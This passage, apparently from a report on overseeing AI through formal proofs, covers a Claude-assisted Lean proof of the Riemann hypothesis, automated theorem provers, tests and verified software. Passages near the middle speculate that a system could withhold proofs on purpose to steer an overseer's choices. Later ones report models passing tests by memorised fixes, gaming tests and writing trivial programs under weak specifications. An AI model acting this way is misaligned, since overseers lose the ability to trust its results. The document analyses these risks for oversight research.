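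Alpöge wrote in his note that he had tried to produce a written version of the proof and reached more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said that this had been a joke and apologized (Techno-Science, 2026). By then the figure had spread widely, and The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated it in December. The page count appeared only in the note, and no part of the Lean argument depended on it.

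The code was much longer than it needed to be. Volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest built the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Automatically removing unused code could shorten it by only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions that prove the same five theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000 and is meant to be short. Sernau said he expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and then packed it into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with direction from Sernau and his colleagues.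 They could change the proof this drastically because the checkers could recheck the result from the beginning. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks of the compact version on 26 November and found no errors.

Even 76,000 lines of Lean do not explain the proof, and no mathematician had read all of it when Sernau released the new versions. Rubinstein has been writing an exposition with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and unfinished, since several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can easily follow. He divides the central argument into 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict because a nonzero whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million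 in size.

By the start of December, two longer expositions were also available, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages prepared by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Root.cz notes that AI did much of the writing and that nobody had independently reviewed either text in full. The expositions are easier to follow than the certified proof, which is difficult to read, but nobody has certified them.

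### Certainty and understanding

Computer scientists were debating whether people could trust unread proofs long before Lean existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a written proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues hear a sketch of the argument, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate, simplify, generalize and use the theorem in their own work. A theorem earns confidence by surviving this process. The paper criticized program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software is correct. De Millo and colleagues expected that nobody would want to read such long and tedious proofs, so these could not earn confidence the way mathematical proofs do.

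The Riemann case is strong evidence against that conclusion, at least for mathematics. People became confident in a proof they had not read, one longer and more tedious than anything De Millo and colleagues had in mind. But their confidence had a social basis. Dozens of people rebuilt the archive, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the result. Mathlib's definition had long been open to public inspection. People had examined the statement and the checkers in roughly the way De Millo and colleagues describe, so they did not need to examine the argument before accepting it.

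An overseer could benefit from the same arrangement, because it could examine a checker once and then use it for many proofs. It would still have to examine each new statement. That step was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and had formalized it before any proof appeared.

The work of restating, simplifying and generalizing the proof began after it had been accepted, and is now done mainly to understand it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that the formalizers found it correct after half a year. They had a human argument to work from, whereas Alpöge's readers received the formal proof first and have to recover the argument from it.

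The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute calls the announcement historic but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It says the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Martin Bridson, its president, said the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize and noted that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

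Several mathematicians agree that a verdict is not enough. James Maynard of Oxford welcomed the solution but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced it, and he wants to know why the hypothesis is true. Eugenia Cheng denies that the AI-generated proof is mathematics. In The Week's summary, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology rather than mountaineering. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If Alpöge's proof contains either, other mathematicians can use it only after someone identifies it.

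These objections do not count against premise 1, which concerns only whether the argument is valid. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. But they need to understand it to judge whether the method would work for a different problem, or which part of it would fail. A judge in a debate may learn some of this from the arguments while deciding who is right. In this case, the checkers accepted the proof within days, and explaining it has become a separate research project.

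The case also provides little evidence about premise 2, because Claude is a language model. It worked with a mathematician who steered the research, and it later wrote documentation for the readable version. According to Anthropic, when Claude produced a smaller result about the zeta function in August, it offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge chose to publish only Lean code in November, although the system that helped him could also write prose. People accepted the proof without a prose argument, but that does not show that a system without language could have found it.

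## Theorem provers that search without natural language

Automated theorem provers are a better test of premise 2 than Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers have built them since the 1950s, and many have never processed natural language.

### Deriving clauses until a contradiction appears

E and Vampire, two well-known traditional provers, work by saturation. The user supplies axioms and a conjecture in first-order logic, a formal language that can state that something is true of all objects of some kind or of at least one. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the conjecture follows from the axioms.

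The prover first rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If the conjecture is that 4 is even, the starting clauses might be:

1. 0 is even.
2. x is not even, or x + 2 is even (for every whole number x).
3. 4 is not even.

Clause 3 is the negation of the conjecture. The prover can combine two clauses when one contains the negation of a statement in the other. Setting x to 0 in clause 2 and combining it with clause 1 leaves "2 is even". Combining this result with clause 2 gives "4 is even", and combining that with clause 3 leaves an empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. This completes the proof, and a checker can go through the combinations that led to the empty clause. Replacing the word "even" with an arbitrary symbol would not change any step.

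Real problems can involve thousands of clauses and far more combinations than a computer can try. The prover therefore keeps one list of clauses it has already combined with each other and another of those still waiting. It repeatedly takes a waiting clause, combines it with every clause on the first list, and adds the results to the waiting list. Success depends heavily on which clause it takes next. A common rule is to prefer short clauses because they are closer to the empty clause, as Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) note in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*.

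People design these rules and write the axioms, but the search itself uses no natural language. Its main limitation is the logic it works in. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) write in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that provers like E and Vampire are extremely efficient within first-order logic but cannot handle many theorems written in modern proof assistants.

### Searching a tree of goals

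Many newer provers work backward from the goal. In one of Lample and colleagues' examples, the prover is given n ≤ m and must prove n + k ≤ m + k. It can use induction on k, which replaces the goal with two subgoals. The first is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which is the assumption. The second is that if the claim holds for k, it also holds for k + 1, and one rewriting step reduces this to something already known. Induction is one of many possible first steps, and each step leads to different subgoals, so the possible proofs form a tree.

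A theorem prover searches what researchers call an AND-OR tree. At an OR node, the prover chooses between steps, and one successful step is enough. At an AND node, a step has produced several subgoals, and the prover must prove all of them. A Go program can concentrate on the replies its opponent is most likely to make, but a proof fails if a single subgoal is impossible, even one that looked easy.

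Lample and colleagues take this into account by estimating the probability that the prover can close each subgoal and multiplying the estimates. A step that leads to subgoals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 gets a value of 0.45. A third subgoal with a probability of 0.1 would lower the value to 0.045. Multiplying treats the subgoals as independent, an assumption they make for simplicity. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source prover for Lean that instead estimates the number of steps still needed and judges a set of subgoals by the hardest one.

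Two learned estimates usually guide the search. The policy, written P(a|s), is the probability that the model gives to step a in proof state s. The value estimates how promising a state is. A rule from AlphaZero combines them by choosing the step with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found after taking step a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s. The constant c determines how much the search explores.

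Suppose c is 1 and the prover has visited a goal 100 times. It has tried rewriting 80 times, with an average value of 0.50, and the policy gives rewriting a probability of 0.6. It has tried induction 20 times, with an average value of 0.40, and the policy gives induction a probability of 0.4. The scores are:

- Rewriting: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.574
- Induction: 0.40 + 0.4 × 10/21 ≈ 0.590

The prover chooses induction, which has the worse average, because it has tried induction less often. If this attempt fails and counts as 0, induction's average falls to 0.381 and its score to about 0.564, so the prover returns to rewriting. If the attempt closes the goal and counts as 1, induction's score rises to about 0.611.

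No part of this procedure requires natural language, but provers differ in how much human writing went into producing their policy and value.

### Provers that never learned from sentences

Kaliszyk and colleagues built a prover called rlCoP that learns from its own proof attempts. It represents each symbol as a number and describes a proof state by counting short sequences of symbols, along with simple facts such as how many goals are still open. Decision trees estimate the policy and the value from these features. rlCoP uses no language model, and it uses symbol names only to distinguish one symbol from another. However, its training problems came from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a collection of formal mathematics written by people over decades.

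On 2,003 of these problems, with a limit of 200,000 inference steps for each, a version that chose its steps at random proved 434. Tree search with a simple hand-written value raised this to 770, but a conventional prover with human-designed search rules proved 876. After 20 rounds of learning, rlCoP proved 1,235. In a larger test on 3,252 problems it had not trained on, rlCoP proved 1,624 and the conventional prover proved 1,143. The comparison somewhat overstates rlCoP's advantage, because the learned guidance made each step take about four times as long.

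*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, which did not need human problems for training. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, AlphaGeometry first runs an engine that applies fixed rules of geometry until it reaches the conclusion or can't derive anything new. The engine gets stuck on this problem, so a neural network proposes an extra point, the midpoint of the base, which the engine uses to complete the proof.

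The network learned to propose such points from synthetic proofs. Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, had the engine derive what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs used a point that was not in the statement, and adding such a point was the step the network had to learn. Trinh and colleagues call the network a language model because it predicts the next symbol in a string, but it trained only on strings of formal geometry.

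AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. Its engine solved 14 without any extra points, 15 when GPT-4 suggested them, and 18 when it used human-designed rules for adding them. The result shows that a network can learn a difficult mathematical skill without reading about it. It doesn't show that provers do better at geometry without natural language, because GPT-4 is now several generations old. People supplied the rules of geometry and translated the 30 problems into a formal language, which could express only 75% of the olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems.

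*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of an area of mathematics and a network with random weights. It makes up conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. A random network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so a program limits each new symbol to those that fit the formal language's grammar and types. The network then learns to produce conjectures that it can prove, but only with difficulty.

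In the early rounds, Minimo proves only about 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but it can learn from the failures. A failed attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo then treats that equation as though it had been the goal. A single search can yield hundreds of such true statements. Without them, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo had become better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game, neither of which it had trained on. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers n and m, which requires induction on the right variable. This is still very basic mathematics, and the longest proofs of Minimo's own conjectures had 11 steps. Poesia and colleagues attribute this limit partly to Minimo having to start every proof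 from the axioms, because it cannot save a theorem and use it in later proofs.

### Provers that started with human writing

Lample and colleagues argue that a network with random settings would never produce a valid proof step. They therefore first trained their prover's network on the LaTeX source of mathematics papers, which contains natural language as well as formulas. This text came to about 6 billion tokens (words and fragments of words and formulas). They then trained the network on human-written proofs from the libraries of Lean and Metamath, another system for formal proofs.

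The prover still improved a lot by learning from its own searches. It proved 61.2% of unseen Metamath theorems within 32 attempts after learning from human proofs, and 72.4% after also learning from its searches. In a separate environment for equations and inequalities, Lample and colleagues generated the training proofs automatically. A network that learned only from those proofs never proved more than 36% of a set of 160 identities, such as formulas for sin(4x). The prover was given no proofs of these identities, but it eventually proved 91.3% of them by searching for proofs and learning from each success. One of its proofs took 117 steps.

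AlphaProof combined this approach with much more training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a pretrained language model that used AlphaZero's method to learn to find proofs in Lean. There were too few formal problems to train on, so Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. This produced many more formal statements than there were original problems, around 80 million according to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. AlphaProof can practice on any statement that it can prove or disprove, so a mistranslated problem is usually still useful for training. But an overseer who submitted a mistranslated question would get an answer to a different question.

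At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together, these solutions would have earned a silver medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. AlphaProof used part of that time to train on variations of the problem it was solving. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

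### Search and language models in 2026

By 2026, most researchers who build provers start with a general language model. They differ in whether the model writes a whole proof at once or proposes one step at a time to a tree search. Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems in Lean. Their prover, which searches step by step with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, solves 79.9% within 32 attempts. In 2022, Lample and colleagues' prover solved 41.0% within 64 attempts. Among models that write whole proofs, one the same size as Wang and colleagues' model solves 76.6%, and Pythagoras-Prover, more than twice as large, solves 86.1%.

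Wang and colleagues warn that these figures don't reflect equal amounts of computing. One of their attempts can include up to 8,192 rounds of search, but most of that search adds little, since the prover already solves 77.0% with 512 rounds per attempt. On problems that the prover could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, training shortened the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2 and made the typical step more than three times as long. The model now fits much of the reasoning into a single step, so its proofs have become more like those of a model that writes Lean directly.

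Even this search-based prover began as Qwen3, a general language model, so the comparison can't show how well a prover could do without natural language. The strongest systems rely on language even more. Aarhus University describes them as typically agent programs built on the largest general models, whether they write formal proofs or ordinary ones. Its example is AlphaProof Nexus, presented by Google DeepMind in May 2026, which has resolved long-standing open problems with machine-checked proofs. The Riemann proof also came from a general model.

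Provers that never learned from natural language are far behind on hard mathematics. Human writing may contain ideas that search rarely finds by itself. The gap may also come from a difference in resources, since Minimo made up only about a thousand conjectures in each area, while AlphaProof practiced on millions of problems. AlphaGeometry caught up with strong human contestants once its developers had generated enough formal data, but they already had an engine that could derive most of the necessary facts. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for mathematics in general.

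### A proof, a disproof or nothing

An overseer who submits a statement to a prover can get back a proof, a disproof (a proof that the statement is false) or nothing. A checker can verify the first two. The prover may return nothing for several reasons other than the statement being false.

The simplest explanation for a failed search is that the prover ran out of time. Other provers had already proved all 2,003 problems in Kaliszyk and colleagues' smaller test, but the conventional prover still failed on 1,127 of them with a limit of 200,000 inference steps. Allowing it twenty times as many steps yielded only 158 more proofs. The two olympiad problems that Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve in 2024 also had solutions. Lample and colleagues' prover labels some goals "invalid", but this means only that all the steps the model suggested failed, and a step it did not suggest might have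 worked.

Giving a theorem prover more time doesn't always help it find a proof. Traditional provers often try all shorter proofs before longer ones, which ensures that they eventually find a proof if one exists. Kaliszyk and colleagues deliberately gave up this guarantee so that rlCoP could reach longer proofs sooner. Without learned guidance, such a prover can follow an infinite branch and miss a one-step proof.

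Even if a prover has the guarantee, an overseer has no general way to know when to stop waiting for a proof. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it has a proof. If an overseer could calculate the longest time the search for any given statement could take, they could run the prover for that long and conclude that no proof exists if none had appeared, which would be an algorithm of the kind Church and Turing ruled out. If someone asks the saturation prover from the earlier example to show that 3 is even, it derives that 2, 4, 6 and so on are even, without ever reaching a contradiction or running out of new clauses. Someone watching it couldn't tell from this alone whether a proof was about to appear. Some statements also have neither a proof nor a disproof from the available axioms, as Kurt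 Gödel showed for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can list.

Some narrower areas do have methods that always reach an answer eventually. Two algebraic methods can in theory decide all 30 geometry problems in Trinh and colleagues' test. But with 48 hours per problem, one solved ten and the other four. An overseer who could wait only that long would have received no answer to most of the problems.

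If a prover's past success rate is known, its failure to find a proof can be some evidence that a statement is false. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the prover finds proofs for 80% of true statements of this kind but never looks for disproofs. If it finds no proof, the probability that the statement is true drops from 50% to about 17%. If the prover also finds disproofs for 80% of false statements, finding neither leaves the probability at 50% and is evidence only that the question is hard. These figures assume that the new statement resembles the earlier ones and that the prover uses the same search effort each time.

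An overseer may not be able to rely on the second condition, because a system that could find a proof but chose not to would return no proof, just like one that had tried and failed. The provers described here have no apparent reason to do this, since their training rewards them only for finding proofs, but a successor with other goals might. Search logs, like those that Wang and colleagues' prover can record, would show how much computing the system had used, but not whether it had avoided the right step or overlooked it. Overseers could test for this by mixing in statements they already know to be provable, although a capable system might recognize them.

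One way to limit the damage is to allow an action only after the system supplies a proof. The system could then block useful actions by staying silent, but it could not get a false statement accepted that way. It could still influence the choice between two acceptable options by proving that the one it prefers is safe and withholding a proof for the other. Its proofs would be valid, and the overseer would have no formal evidence that the other option was just as good.

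### Who asks the question

A prover tries to prove the statement it is given and does not check whether that statement covers everything the overseer cares about. A proof that a trip to Bali fits the budget will not show whether the traveler has a valid passport. An overseer can sometimes learn more from a proof than that the statement is true. Trinh and colleagues traced which facts AlphaGeometry had used in one olympiad proof and found that one of the premises was unnecessary, so the theorem was more general than the translated problem. But they learned this by examining a proof of the original statement, which would not have revealed a concern that nobody had formalized.

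Unlike the other provers, Minimo generates its own conjectures. It looks for statements that are hard for it to prove, and it often makes them harder simply by making them longer. One of its most difficult conjectures about groups, structures with a multiplication-like operation, adds several redundant multiplications by the identity element, which works like the number 1. Poesia and colleagues leave open how to get a system to look for useful or interesting statements. An overseer would need something more specific, a system that looks for statements that matter to the people relying on it.

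For now, the statement to be proved has to come from outside the prover. People wrote the Mizar problems, translated the olympiad problems by hand, and chose the axioms that Minimo started from. Some olympiad problems ask for a number or a set of solutions, but AlphaProof needs a definite claim to prove, so Google DeepMind's team also included people working on informal systems that helped determine the final answers. A successor system without natural language could take over the search for a proof, but someone else would still have to turn the overseer's concern into a claim.

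### Proving theorems and reporting plans

In mathematics, premise 2 is true in the sense that systems without natural language can produce proofs that a checker accepts. Saturation provers have done this for decades, and Minimo learned to do it from axioms alone. It is less clear how far such systems could go without human writing. The evidence covers basic logic and arithmetic, problems from a formal library, and olympiad geometry, but not the research mathematics that general language models now produce.

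A successor system might become much better at proving theorems and still be unable to report its plans to an overseer. Minimo's axioms for arithmetic include symbols for zero, addition and the next number, but none for Minimo itself or its next action, so no theorem it proves in this language can be about its plans. The policy and the visit counts determine which step it will try next, but neither appears in the finished proof.

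In principle, people could extend the formal language to describe a whole neural network, since a network is a series of calculations, and ask for a proof that it will not choose a certain action. They would have to supply the description, which could run to billions of numbers, and define the action in terms of the network's output. A system that plans in its own internal numbers would not supply that definition just because it is good at proofs. A proof about one action would still leave the rest of the plan undescribed, and the overseer would have to know which action to ask about next.

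## Programs, tests and typed specifications as answers

Someone has to state a claim before a prover can work on it, but a program can itself be the answer to a question. A successor system that synthesizes programs would give people ordinary code. An overseer who receives a program for planning bus timetables can run it with a smaller budget or a closed road and see what changes, which partly replaces asking a follow-up question. She can't run it on every input, so she also needs evidence about the ones she hasn't tried. Types, tests and proofs all provide such evidence, but they rule out very different amounts of error.

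### Three strengths of evidence

Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of whole numbers. Its type specifies that it takes a list of whole numbers and returns another. A compiler that checks types will reject code that returns a word or a single number. This check covers every input without running the program, but many incorrect programs pass it. A program that reverses the list has the right type, and so does one that always returns an empty list.

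A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Both of those programs fail a test with the input [3, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 3], but a program that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes it.

A proof that a program meets a full specification covers every input, as a type check does, and can be as precise about the output as a test. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a function's name and types together with the conditions it must satisfy. Preconditions must be true of the input before the program runs, and postconditions must be true of the output afterward. The proof shows that the postconditions hold whenever the preconditions do, but it does not establish anything about inputs that violate the preconditions.

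One task is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the ones digit first. The precondition is that both lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the result does too, and that its value is the sum of the two input values. Given [0, 1] and [1, 1], which stand for 2 and 3, the program must return a list that stands for 5. Both [1, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1, 0] are acceptable, because a zero in the highest place doesn't change the value and the specification doesn't restrict the list's length.

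In a language like Lean, propositions are types, so a programmer can define a type whose members are lists paired with proofs that they are in order. Checking that a value has this type includes checking the proof. The strength of a typed specification's guarantee depends on which properties the programmer includes in the type.

Other tools automate more of the proof. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turn the code and its conditions into logical formulas. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the program violate the postcondition, much as engineers do when checking circuits. Loops make this harder because the number of repetitions depends on the input. The programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For a program that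 sorts by inserting one number at a time, the invariant might be that the first k numbers are in order and the list still contains its original numbers. Once k reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order.

### Specifying a sorting program

An obvious postcondition for a sorting program is that the output is sorted, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this condition, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A checker would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the condition.

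The usual remedy is to also require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items appearing the same number of times. Given [3, 1, 3], a program must then return [1, 3, 3], not the empty list or [1, 3]. For whole numbers, requiring a sorted permutation allows exactly one output for each input.

These conditions don't limit how the program produces the sorted list. A program could try every possible order until it found the sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so it might never finish in practice, but it would still satisfy the specification. The conditions also allow the program to delete a file or send the list to somebody else. A specification can cover running time and side effects too, if its writer thinks of them.

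### How much a passed test shows

Tests don't require a specification for every input, and a tester can calculate how much they establish. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it might receive, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently at random. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 tests all pass, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

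The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution she tested. If every test list had at most 100 numbers, the program could fail on every list of a million numbers without affecting the result. Rare failures matter more when someone else chooses the inputs. A program that fails only when the list contains one particular 64-bit number will almost certainly pass any feasible number of random tests. Its failure rate on random lists is tiny, but an attacker who knows the number can make it fail every time.

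The calculation also holds only if nobody adapted the program to the tests. If a developer revises a program until it passes a fixed set of 300 tests, passing them is no longer evidence of a failure rate below 1%. Systems trained against tests have sometimes learned to pass the tests rather than do the task. Bursuc and colleagues withhold unit tests (small tests of individual functions) from the models they evaluate because a model can easily write code that passes all the tests it has seen.

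### Tests that ask for the wrong thing

Hiding the tests doesn't help if they check for something other than what the task requires. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming ability, contains 500 problems from real Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the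 task description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed because they used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention. The original fix for one of these problems had addressed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. Even if every other problem is sound, about 16% of the benchmark is flawed, although three experts had reviewed each problem before it was included. The selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incorrect work. The second kind is more dangerous for an overseer, but it shows up among the model's successes, which the auditors mostly didn't examine.

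The audit also found that some models had passed flawed tests by reproducing the original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned which version of the software had introduced it. The investigators could detect the memorization because the model reasons in English. A successor system without language could pass the same test without leaving such evidence.

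OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The research organization Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In effect, each set of tests is a specification that its writers never stated in full. A formal specification avoids part of this problem because the system receives the exact statement that the checker will use, including the function's name, though it can still be the wrong statement.

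### Bugs in verified software

Verified software has existed long enough for others to have looked for bugs in it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They gave each program to several compilers, which translate it into processor instructions, and compared the results. A valid test program has only one correct result, so if the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and nobody has to know the correct result in advance. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced incorrect code without a warning.

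Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. They first found six bugs that made it produce wrong code. One made a compiled function report that −1 was not less than a value that is always 0 or 1. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the program and prepares it for translation, and all six bugs were there. Two further bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number within an instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool would catch numbers that were too large, and it did.

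The main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test the new version and found no more wrong code. CompCert had none of the errors that they had found in the optimizing stages of all the other compilers. This result is impressive, but Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings, decimal numbers or recursion (functions that call themselves), so it is little evidence of how CompCert handles them.

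Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each prototype coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data, and each has a machine-checked proof.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk, or in the libraries and runtime that it relies on. Verdi, for example, erased the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could destroy data. A client could also hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. Another bug was in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and the server crashed. The proof covered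 what the function would return but not how much memory it would need, just as the sorting specification leaves out running time.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. The servers did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable this feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The other bug, in Chapar, was a check that examined the wrong variable and could never fail.

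The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's error count but ignored a second message that appeared when the solver crashed, so after a crash it accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. A packaging mistake made the solver crash, so a developer could have run into both problems together.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked for errors in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the servers reach agreement. They found none, but users and developers of four widely used systems without such proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. This suggests that verification works well for the parts it covers, though the comparison is loose because the unverified systems had many more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified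 Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that a fair comparison would show which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources; Fonseca and colleagues' results don't show this.

The bugs show where to look for the remaining errors. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An overseer who receives verified code would learn more from testing its connections to other software than from rechecking the verified part.

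### Generating code with proofs

Most software has no formal proof of correctness because writing one costs too much. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof.

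Kleppmann expects AI to change whether formal verification is worth the effort. Language models are learning to write proofs, and a proof checker catches their mistakes. AI also increases the need for verification, since people would otherwise have to review the code it writes. Kleppmann would prefer a proof to a review, and he thinks people may eventually stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they don't look at a compiler's output. He concedes that the difficulty would move to the specification, but writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

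In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested how well language models could generate code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, which they call "vericoding". Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications collected from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and software documentation. In the main experiments, each of nine language models usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure. The models could not change the specification, and a separate program checked for tricks such as telling the verifier to assume something false.

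| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The rates in the last column are higher because the models solved different problems. An overseer could achieve these rates by running all nine models and keeping any solution the checker accepts. She could not do this with nine prose arguments, because she would have to judge each one herself.

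The models usually wrote the code with little trouble but failed at the proof. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low success rate in Lean partly to training that focused on mathematics. The models they used are now several generations old, and verification was already improving quickly. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs that need only a proof, the best model solved 68% in June 2024 and 89% about a year later.

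When Bursuc and colleagues added an English description to the formal specifications of tasks in the Verina benchmark, the models' results did not improve significantly. In Dafny, the share of tasks that at least one model solved went from 87.3% to 86.6%. A formal specification was therefore enough to convey what the program had to do in these tasks. The experiment doesn't show that a system could learn to write such programs without language, since all nine models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

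In the benchmark, the checker also accepted correct proofs of something other than what the original task required. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, and found this problem in roughly a quarter of them. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. When a specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one.

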